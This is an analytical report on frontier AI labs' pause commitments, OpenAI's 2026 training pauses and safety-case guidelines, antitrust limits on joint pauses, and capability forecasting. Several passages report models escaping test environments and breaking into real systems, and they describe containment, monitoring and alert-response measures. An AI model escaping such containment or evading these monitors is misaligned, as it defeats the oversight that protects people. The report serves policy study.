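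Amazon and xAI made promises mainly about deployment. Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025), the company will not deploy a model that passes a critical capability threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place, and staff report such results to senior leaders. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) sets numerical limits for deployment, including an unusually concrete but not very strict requirement that a model give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK.

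| Company | What triggers a halt | What the company halts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A highly capable model, in the situations in Appendix A | Development and deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A model at the Critical level, before OpenAI has specified safeguards for it | Further development | Company leaders; a board committee can overrule them |
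| Meta (February 2025) | A critical risk that Meta cannot reduce enough | Development | Senior leaders |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | An inadequate safety case at a critical level | External launch and some internal deployment | Internal councils |
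| Amazon (February 2025) | A critical capability without appropriate safeguards | Deployment | Senior leaders |
| xAI (August 2025) | A result outside its limits | Deployment | The company |

Most of these triggers require a model to test, so they cannot stop a company's first dangerous training run from starting, though they could stop the next one. If the example company tested its previous model in January 2027 and found it at OpenAI's Critical level, a halt to further development should rule out training a larger successor in March, although the company might argue that a new model is a separate project. If the previous model was safely below the threshold, training would start on time, and only a bad result from an intermediate test could interrupt it. In either case, nobody outside the company takes part in the decision.

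Like Anthropic, other companies have made their promises depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that relaxing the requirements will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

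### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic argues in versions 3.0 and 3.4 that the risk to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without strong ones, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence how others behave. The world could then be more dangerous than if it had continued. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

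The argument is strongest for misuse after release. If a rival already sells a model that can help someone build a weapon, Anthropic protects few people by withholding an equally capable one. The argument is weaker for accidents and theft during training, because each company that trains a dangerous model adds its own chance of disaster, however careless its rivals are. Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and that some broke into real systems.

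A calculation shows how much the argument has to assume. Suppose that three companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming year through training or internal use. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one company pauses for the whole year, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4.0%. For the pause to make that year more dangerous overall, the loss of a careful competitor would have to raise the chance at each of the other two by about half, from 2% to about 3%.

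The numbers are invented, and a year is too short to capture everything Anthropic fears. A company that falls behind in 2027 may have less influence in 2029, when the models are more dangerous. A pause may also only postpone the company's own 2% unless it uses the time to improve its safeguards. Still, the calculation shows that Anthropic's argument depends on how strongly its rivals would react, and neither version of the policy offers evidence about that. The argument also depends on the length of the pause, since two years away from the frontier could plausibly ruin a company's influence, but six weeks probably would not.

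Anthropic's recent conduct supports this. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company was delaying the public release of its latest model by six weeks and restricting employees' use of it because its safeguards were not good enough. He said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day of trading is weak evidence about long-term competition, but investors evidently did not think a short delay would be ruinous.

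None of these measures required Anthropic to stop a training run. The closest is a trial two-week delay before the company uses a new frontier model to help train later ones. The delay would give staff time to examine the model before it can influence later models, and could postpone the start of a training run that depends on it.

### The critics

The most prominent criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds its own successors) while racing to build it first. It also says that Anthropic "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and is "not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including Nobel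 Prize and Turing Award winners. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute also published a condemnation on 18 November, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Anthropic did "weaken" its promise about training, but not "quietly", since it published a long explanation on the day of the change and admitted which parts of its original plan had failed. Some signatories, including a co-founder of xAI and a co-founder of Hugging Face, which publishes open models, have commercial interests of their own. But that does not answer the more serious charge that Anthropic helps to create the race it cites as its reason for not pausing.

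Amodei partly concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more effectively, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a pause by the leader would take some pressure off its rivals, so their pace cannot be treated as fixed. The first promise in Appendix A reflects this idea, but it applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else is close. A company with a narrow lead also puts pressure on its rivals, perhaps more than one far ahead.

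People also disagree about what the old promise meant. In a discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that an earlier article on "if-then" commitments had not explicitly promised a unilateral pause. But the article had said that companies would delay development if necessary, and the participant thought it strange to read into this an unstated exception for cases where others did not delay. The article also warned that enforcement might fail and leave only responsible companies bound, so both sides can find support in it. The exceptions published in versions 1.0 and 2.2 suggest that a careful reader should have expected Anthropic to reconsider if its rivals behaved badly, but they do not suggest that it would withdraw the general commitment before that happened.

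Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he now argues for slowing down. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to two legal methods: limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for developing safer technology. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted.

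This proposal is close to the promise that Anthropic gave up in February, except that a government body would be the judge. Dropping the promise while supporting such a rule for everyone is consistent if the problem is that stopping alone would harm a company too much. But until the rule takes effect, Anthropic has little to lose by supporting it, because it can follow a looser rule itself.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

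If a company would lose too much by pausing alone and legislation is slow, companies could agree to pause together. In the United States, such an agreement may conflict with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit output, which a joint delay of new models could closely resemble.

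A safety motive may not protect a joint pause from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts often judge safety standards more leniently, so AI companies could describe a joint pause as one, but this might not work for an agreement to stop training.

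On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

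The plaintiffs face considerable difficulty because companies may respond to each other's public behaviour without having agreed to anything, and *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires a complaint to include facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement. Statements by several chief executives that slower development would be wise are weak evidence of one, particularly if their companies kept training. A promise such as "we will pause if you do" would be riskier, because it might become an agreement if a rival accepted it. Appendix A carries less of this risk, since Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards and does not ask them to hold back their products.

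Altman's position therefore holds for much safety work, but less well for a joint halt. Companies can each adopt stronger security or postpone their own training runs, and they can share research on how to test models. They need legal protection mainly to agree on when they will all stop, and such an agreement would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most of those who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which discussions are acceptable, but customers could still sue.

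Legislation would avoid most of these problems. American antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby for a restriction, even if they could not lawfully agree to it among themselves, and a federal duty to pause would not depend on any agreement between them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes part of the work toward legislation, a policy framework on the pace of AI development. It is due by January 15, 2027, six and a half weeks before the example run would start.

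## What does OpenAI require before a reinforcement learning run?

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models twice in 2026, both times after its models reached computer systems that should have been closed to them. During the second pause, it published guidelines that would require staff to justify a reinforcement learning run in writing before continuing it.

### Two pauses and a run on hold

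On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

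On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in RL training, which covered its latest models intended for deployment. The pause was probably already over, since the announcement described it in the past tense. Staff had used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them in tests and extend monitoring to more of the work. Immediately after the first incident, OpenAI had also paused any research job in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with possible internet access. This earlier pause would have interrupted many RL runs.

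OpenAI reviewed the interrupted training jobs individually and let each resume when it met new requirements for isolation from the internet and other systems. It also made monitoring compulsory for every reinforcement learning run with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Many Astra jobs were still waiting to resume on 18 August, and safety and alignment research had priority.

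OpenAI's largest planned RL run also remained on hold. The company wanted to train and test at a smaller scale first, to see how the model behaved, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. It did not say when it would decide or what test results would allow the run to start. OpenAI does not appear to have announced since then whether it started, changed or dropped the run. It has released Astra, but it never said which model the run was for, so the release does not show whether the run took place.

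The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI used the time to investigate the cause and to block internet access at two more independent layers. The public learned of this pause about eight days after it began, on the day OpenAI published its guidelines.

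### What the safety document must cover

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, states that developers should have to set out their safety measures in a structured document "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

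The word "continuing" leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers new runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese business journalist 卜, describes the rule as applying before a team starts or continues a run. That reading is more sensible because it would be odd to require a safety argument halfway through a run but not at the beginning. OpenAI may have chosen the word because its own training was paused that day and it next had to decide whether to continue.

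According to 卜, the document should cover three subjects. The first is how the training discourages bad behaviour. Staff and automated tools should check the data, the tasks and the scoring software so that the model cannot earn high scores by cheating. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

The document should also describe how the developer contains the model, including how testers continually try to find weaknesses, and how the developer keeps a tamper-proof record of what the model does in training, evaluation and internal use. Finally, it should describe the developer's monitoring, which should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and the deadline for staff to respond to serious alerts.

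A team can prepare much of this before the first RL update. It can inspect tasks, test whether its computers are isolated and decide who answers alerts overnight. But RL changes the model's behaviour, so a safety case based on earlier evidence may be sound in the first week and out of date by the sixth. That is a good reason to require a safety case before a team continues a run as well as before it starts.

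### Dissent, vetoes and alerts

Once the training team has written its case, a member of another team writes a dissenting report. This person looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond. The procedure addresses a common weakness of safety cases, which is that their authors usually want the project to go ahead. Its value will depend partly on how much time the dissenter has and whether criticising a colleague's flagship run damages the dissenter's career.

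Senior leaders then review the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run under the new guidelines. This is stricter than the procedure in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, under which company leaders decide after receiving advice from an internal group.

Three vetoes add more protection when the reviewers think independently. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, three independent reviewers have a 7 in 8 chance that at least one will notice it. If they all rely on the same briefing and react to it in the same way, the chance is only 1 in 2. The dissenting report should help by giving them a second account of the risk.

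A reorganisation has also made the head of safety's position more important. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). If so, much of the company's expertise on severe risks reaches the review through Jain, who is one of the people with a veto.

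The guidelines also provide for oversight from outside management. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, should be able to see the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check that it is true. The guidelines don't list a committee vote among these steps, but the committee may not need one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the committee as "supposedly" having an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a model's release. The group's wording reflects doubt about whether the committee uses that power. Access to safety cases would at least give the committee something specific to object to before a run goes ahead.

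Under OpenAI's guidelines, the leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI hopes this will lead training teams to pursue safety and alignment on their own initiative. The effect could be considerable in a company where people build their reputations on successful runs. But if reviewers count incidents, a leader also has a reason to keep minor ones quiet. The guidelines partly counter this by requiring investigators to update staff regularly, publish their findings when they finish, and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

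After approval, if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must activate a plan for pausing every affected run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

The automatic pause applies to alerts that nobody answers, so it would not have prevented the delay on 20 September. According to 日本時事新聞, a person began examining that day's alert within three minutes of detection, but staff stopped the job only two and a half hours later. A rule from August is more relevant to this case. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was of this kind, staff missed the limit by about two hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes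 the company's central system for stopping research jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene but does not speed up the decision itself.

### Which rules are in force?

OpenAI has described these measures with varying firmness, and some of them became firmer during the autumn.

| Measure | Status in OpenAI's announcements |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of RL runs with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Required since August |
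| A pause if staff cannot dismiss a critical alert within 30 minutes | Current practice in August |
| Safety document, dissenting report, vetoes, performance reviews and automatic pause | Recommended in September, with implementation under way |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | A long-term aim |
| A framework that codifies the September guidelines | In preparation in September |
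| A central system that stops a job within 35 seconds | In operation by November |
| Safety reviews before internal use and before release | Required by November |

The approval process for RL, the most ambitious part, is therefore more than a proposal but not yet a rule. OpenAI said in September that it was putting the recommendations into practice and expected to keep revising them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, reports that the company has introduced safety cases, so the work has evidently progressed. Outsiders still cannot tell whether a particular run had a dissenting report, or whether anyone has ever used a veto.

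OpenAI also promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, notes that most of the framework dates from December 2023. OpenAI appears not to have published a revision by early December 2026, so the latest version is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025. Its halt clause still concerns models at the Critical level, and the newer rules on RL are in separate posts that OpenAI can change at any time.

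The law adds little to OpenAI's own requirements before an RL run. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and EU rules, and the assessments in it cover models that the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. A model in the middle of an RL run usually hasn't been deployed in either way. California's SB 53 probably does not legally require OpenAI to follow the September guidelines unless the company adds them to that framework.

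### Does OpenAI have a rule for pretraining?

The September guidelines have "frontier AI training" in their title, but they require a safety document only for reinforcement learning. Under the November review process, a model goes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and it must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Training belongs to the research stage, so the first of these reviews comes when staff want to use the model for ordinary work. OpenAI may halt training or withhold release if the evidence falls short, but it has announced no comparable review before training begins.

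Suppose the developer in the example spends the first 120 days of its run on pretraining and the last 60 on RL. If it followed OpenAI's guidelines, it would need a safety document by 29 June 2027, when RL begins. By then it would have used 2×10^26 FLOP and spent $200 million. A veto could still prevent the RL stage, but the reviewers would know that the company had already spent two-thirds of the run's budget on a base model with little commercial value without further training.

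It makes sense to concentrate on RL because a model in pretraining predicts text and does not normally act on anything, whereas in RL it may run code and use tools for weeks, taking far too many actions for people to check one by one. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gives this as a reason for strict controls in research, along with the models' unfinished safety training. It also mentions some large experiments, including one in which 10,000 agents worked together on a mathematical problem.

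But the choice of pretraining data is hard to undo later, and a thief can steal a base model as easily as a finished one. OpenAI's general security measures may well protect base models too, but OpenAI doesn't require anyone outside the training team to approve the data and security before pretraining. It refused to start the held run until it had more evidence, which suggests that it can impose such a check when it wants to.

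### Did an earlier promise force OpenAI to stop?

OpenAI told Axios that the Preparedness Framework required it to slow development of Astra, and Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that threshold, so it could have argued that the commitment did not yet apply, but it chose the cautious reading. It still continued some training in environments that met the new security requirements, apparently because it considered these the safeguards the commitment called for.

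The promise explains the other measures less well. The August pause in RL covered the latest models intended for deployment, whether or not they were near the Critical level. OpenAI cited the growing risks of internal development and wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In September, OpenAI stopped after an incident during training, although the framework had no clause requiring a halt in that case. The stop lasted longer than was needed to shut down the job that had gone wrong.

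So a company can stop for safety reasons even when no prior commitment forces it to. The cost was also bearable. If the example developer lost two weeks and then another 11 days, and could not use its chips for anything else, the delay would cost about $42 million at the run's average rate, or 14% of the budget. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether, and that Anthropic thought its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary.

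However, the circumstances were unusually favourable to a pause. OpenAI had just had an embarrassing failure that affected another company, and it expected to resume within weeks. It would be much harder for a company to stop because of a worrying forecast, before anything had gone wrong and without knowing when it could resume. The held run comes closest to that situation, but unfortunately what happened to it is unknown.

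A written commitment would have made these decisions easier to check. OpenAI alone decided how much work to stop and when it had learned enough to resume, and outsiders heard about each pause late. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who would hold one of the vetoes, seems to accept that voluntary restraint has limits. As summarised by Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but could not solve the problem alone. He also wrote that commitments to formal safety standards needed outside enforcement, including through international coordination.

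## Does any rule require a forecast of what a model will be able to do?

No law now in force requires a developer to predict, before training, what a particular model will be able to do. The EU's duty to notify applies earliest, but it depends on planned compute, which a provider can estimate to within 30% without knowing whether the model will be able to hack into a bank's systems. Early drafts of SB 1047 came closest to requiring a capability forecast, but lawmakers dropped the idea within five months.

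### The limited duty exemption

In April 2024, the California Legislature turned SB 1047's compulsory determination about hazardous capabilities into an optional "limited duty exemption". To claim it before training, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. This forecast had to include a safety margin and allow for changes after training, including fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out hazardous capabilities.

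The April text offered one fairly concrete way to qualify for an exemption. The planned model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another model that already had an exemption. It also could not have greater general capability than that model. This would seldom have helped, because the bill at that stage covered any model that used more than 10^26 operations or could be expected to perform as well as one that did. A developer would have had to expect its very large model to do worse than one below both limits. A developer might expect that of a narrow scientific model or a very inefficient training run, but companies train frontier models because they expect them to beat earlier ones.

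A developer that claimed the exemption had to certify its reasons to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. In return, it was exempt from all the duties before training, including those on security and shutdown. A developer that claimed the exemption by mistake, but in good faith, could stay within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. For the example run, the deadline would be 26 September 2027. By then the developer would have trained a dangerous model for six months without the protection against theft that the bill required for other covered models.

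The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) explains why the exemption was removed in June. The committee found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it before making the determination. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models.

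The Chamber was right that a developer could not test a model before training it, but wrong about the consequence. The determination had been optional since April, so a developer that could not make it could still train the model by meeting the ordinary duties, and could claim the exemption after testing the finished model.

The committee's other, stronger reason was that the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, so exempting some of them from all duties made little sense. After the amendments, every developer of a covered model had to prepare a protocol and assess the risks, whatever it expected the model to be like.

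### Timelines in the EU Code of Practice

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must forecast capabilities, though not for a particular training run. Under Measure 1.1 in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a company must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier "already reached by any of their existing models". It makes a separate estimate for each risk that it has divided into tiers. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company can draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts produced with other providers. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

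METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, shows how a company might state such a forecast. For cyber offence, the company fills in the probability that it will exceed its current highest tier within a certain number of months, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its forecast.

Suppose the example company enters 4, 10 and 24 months in the framework it confirms on 12 February 2027. Training ends about six and a half months later. By the company's figures, the chance that it will have a model in the next cyber tier by then is between 10% and 50%. But the estimate covers all of the company's models, so if a second run were under way, the same three numbers would apply to both, and readers could not tell from the framework which run was the dangerous one.

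The Code does not make the start of training depend on the estimate either. The estimate could still matter under Measure 4.2, which requires signatories to act if a model's risks will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. A company that had estimated a 90% chance of reaching a higher tier by August could hardly argue in July that this was unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason to write vague estimates, though they have little to fear from honest mistakes, since the Code's recitals treat information about future developments as subject to change.

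Two other measures involve looser forecasts. One requires each signatory to set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should stop, in light of the "current and expected capabilities" of its models. This may be the most useful forecast in the Code because it affects which defences the company has to build.

The Model Report, due at release, must describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ in capabilities and propensities (what they tend to do). If the example company releases its model on 1 November 2027, its description of planned techniques will cover the period to about 1 May 2028. An established company might therefore give the AI Office a rough description of its next model before training starts, but only if its release schedule allows it.

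Outside the Code, the Commission asks for predicted benchmark results only when a provider contests its model's systemic-risk classification.

### Forecasts in company frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in beta in December 2023, gave forecasts a larger role than any of these rules. The company promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safeguards. If it reached High risk in any category, or forecast that it would, it had to strengthen its security by the time it got there. A similar rule applied to Critical risk. A forecast alone could therefore oblige OpenAI to start work on safeguards before it had trained the model.

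The April 2025 version ties its main requirements to the level a model has reached. Forecasts can help staff prepare, but they do not trigger the halt at the Critical level. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 in response to preliminary evidence about a model that already existed.

Google DeepMind has relied on early-warning tests, which involve a less obvious forecast. In its first framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models each time "effective compute" grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a run that is twice as efficient counts double. Because a model might become dangerous between tests, Google DeepMind planned to set the warning threshold below the dangerous level. To decide how far below, it had to predict how much the model could improve before the next test.

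Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety buffer. Passing was supposed to mean that even a model trained with six times as much effective compute would not reach the next danger level. The next tests were due at four times, so staff could continue training while they ran them.

Suppose the example company had followed this policy and its previous model, trained with 10^26 FLOP, had passed. The new run uses 3×10^26 FLOP. With unchanged methods, the scaling rule would require no test during the run, because the whole run falls below the fourfold mark. If the company had meanwhile doubled the efficiency of its training, the new model would end at six times the effective compute of the old one, exactly at the edge of the buffer. A test would fall due at the fourfold mark, on 29 June 2027, when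 two-thirds of the run was over. (The policy also required tests every three months, which could come sooner.)

The calculation is simple, but it depends on knowing that six times the compute will not produce the dangerous ability. In October 2024, Anthropic said that in one area of risk it had not designed its tests to establish this sixfold buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

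It also disclosed that some tests had not used basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. These omissions make any forecast less reliable, because a company that underestimates its current model will probably underestimate the next one too.

In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of whether further training would improve a model's results before the next full round of tests. It also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Both changes were understandable, but together they left more time between tests and no fixed margin for improvement in the model during that time. Version 3.0 relies mainly on published risk reports and appears to contain no numerical buffer. Its conditional promises still require forecasts, but the policy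 sets no standard for making them.

### How accurate are capability forecasts?

Developers can predict some results of training accurately. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. But on one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend. A low loss makes a model better at many things, but a developer can't tell from the loss which ones.

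These methods also work best when developers keep training models in the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress clearly accelerated on several measures, apparently starting with the release of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models heavily with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have missed the change. Epoch AI adds that progress may have accelerated less on tasks whose answers are hard to check, so the new trend may not apply to them.

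In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have made good predictions.

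Some of the errors were very large. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. This was well above the average forecast, but models reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

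Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd's prediction of AI companies' revenue may prove too high. Todd also identifies two correctable mistakes. One was to average the slow trend before 2024 with the faster one after it. The other was to misread benchmark scores, which follow a curve where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both and then made better forecasts.

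This record is a strong argument against an exemption like the one in the early version of SB 1047. If most forecasts are too low, a rule that removes duties when the developer predicts a harmless model will often exempt models that turn out to be dangerous. A forecast that leads a company to strengthen security early is less risky, since a false alarm wastes money and time but does not leave a dangerous model unprotected.

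Todd's results also suggest that regulators might want forecasts from the companies, whose leaders had the best general sense of the pace of progress. But those leaders were speaking to investors, customers and the public, who tend to reward ambitious predictions. If a high forecast triggered expensive duties, they would have a reason to predict slower progress. A regulator could at least compare the forecasts it receives with those the companies give to others. In its stock market filing of November 2026, for example, Anthropic based its finding about automated AI research partly on what it expected from future models.

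### What the time-horizon trend predicts

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do. It is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

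If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, during a six-month training run, from 27 hours to roughly 86. Over three months it would grow by a factor of about 1.8, so a forecast has to cover more growth when a company tests every six months instead of every three.

The result depends on which trend the forecaster uses. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) calculates separate doubling times for different periods.

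| Period | Doubling time | Growth over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as of August 2025 | About 210 days | 1.8 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 2.0 times |
| 2025, up to August | About 135 days | 2.6 times |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 3.2 times |

A company that planned a run in 2025 using the historical average would have allowed for much less growth than the later trend implies. Future changes are no easier to predict. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Tenfold a year equals doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

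The growth rate is at least fairly robust to errors in METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If it were 10% longer or shorter, the time horizon would still grow by a factor of 2.9 to 3.6 in six months.

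The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, a practice that might affect the doubling time too.

For a rule based on a danger threshold, uncertainty in the horizon matters more than uncertainty in its growth. Suppose a company sets a cyber tier at attacks that would take an expert 100 hours, its best model has a measured horizon of 27 hours on such tasks, and cyber abilities follow METR's general trend, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. Reaching 100 hours takes log₂(100/27), or about 1.9, doublings, which is 6.8 months. But if the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by log₂(2.3) × 3.6, or about 4.3 months, in either direction. The company could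 cross its threshold in anywhere from 2.5 to 11 months, so it could not tell from the trend whether a six-month training run would end above or below the threshold.

Even that calculation assumes more than the trend can support. METR's trend compares the best models from different companies as they appear, not one model at different points in training. It gives a company little help if its new model departs from the trend because of unusual data or a much longer reinforcement learning stage. The trend is also based on software tasks, so it is a poor guide to abilities that depend on other skills. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of METR's new tasks required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than humans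 at scoring philosophical arguments.

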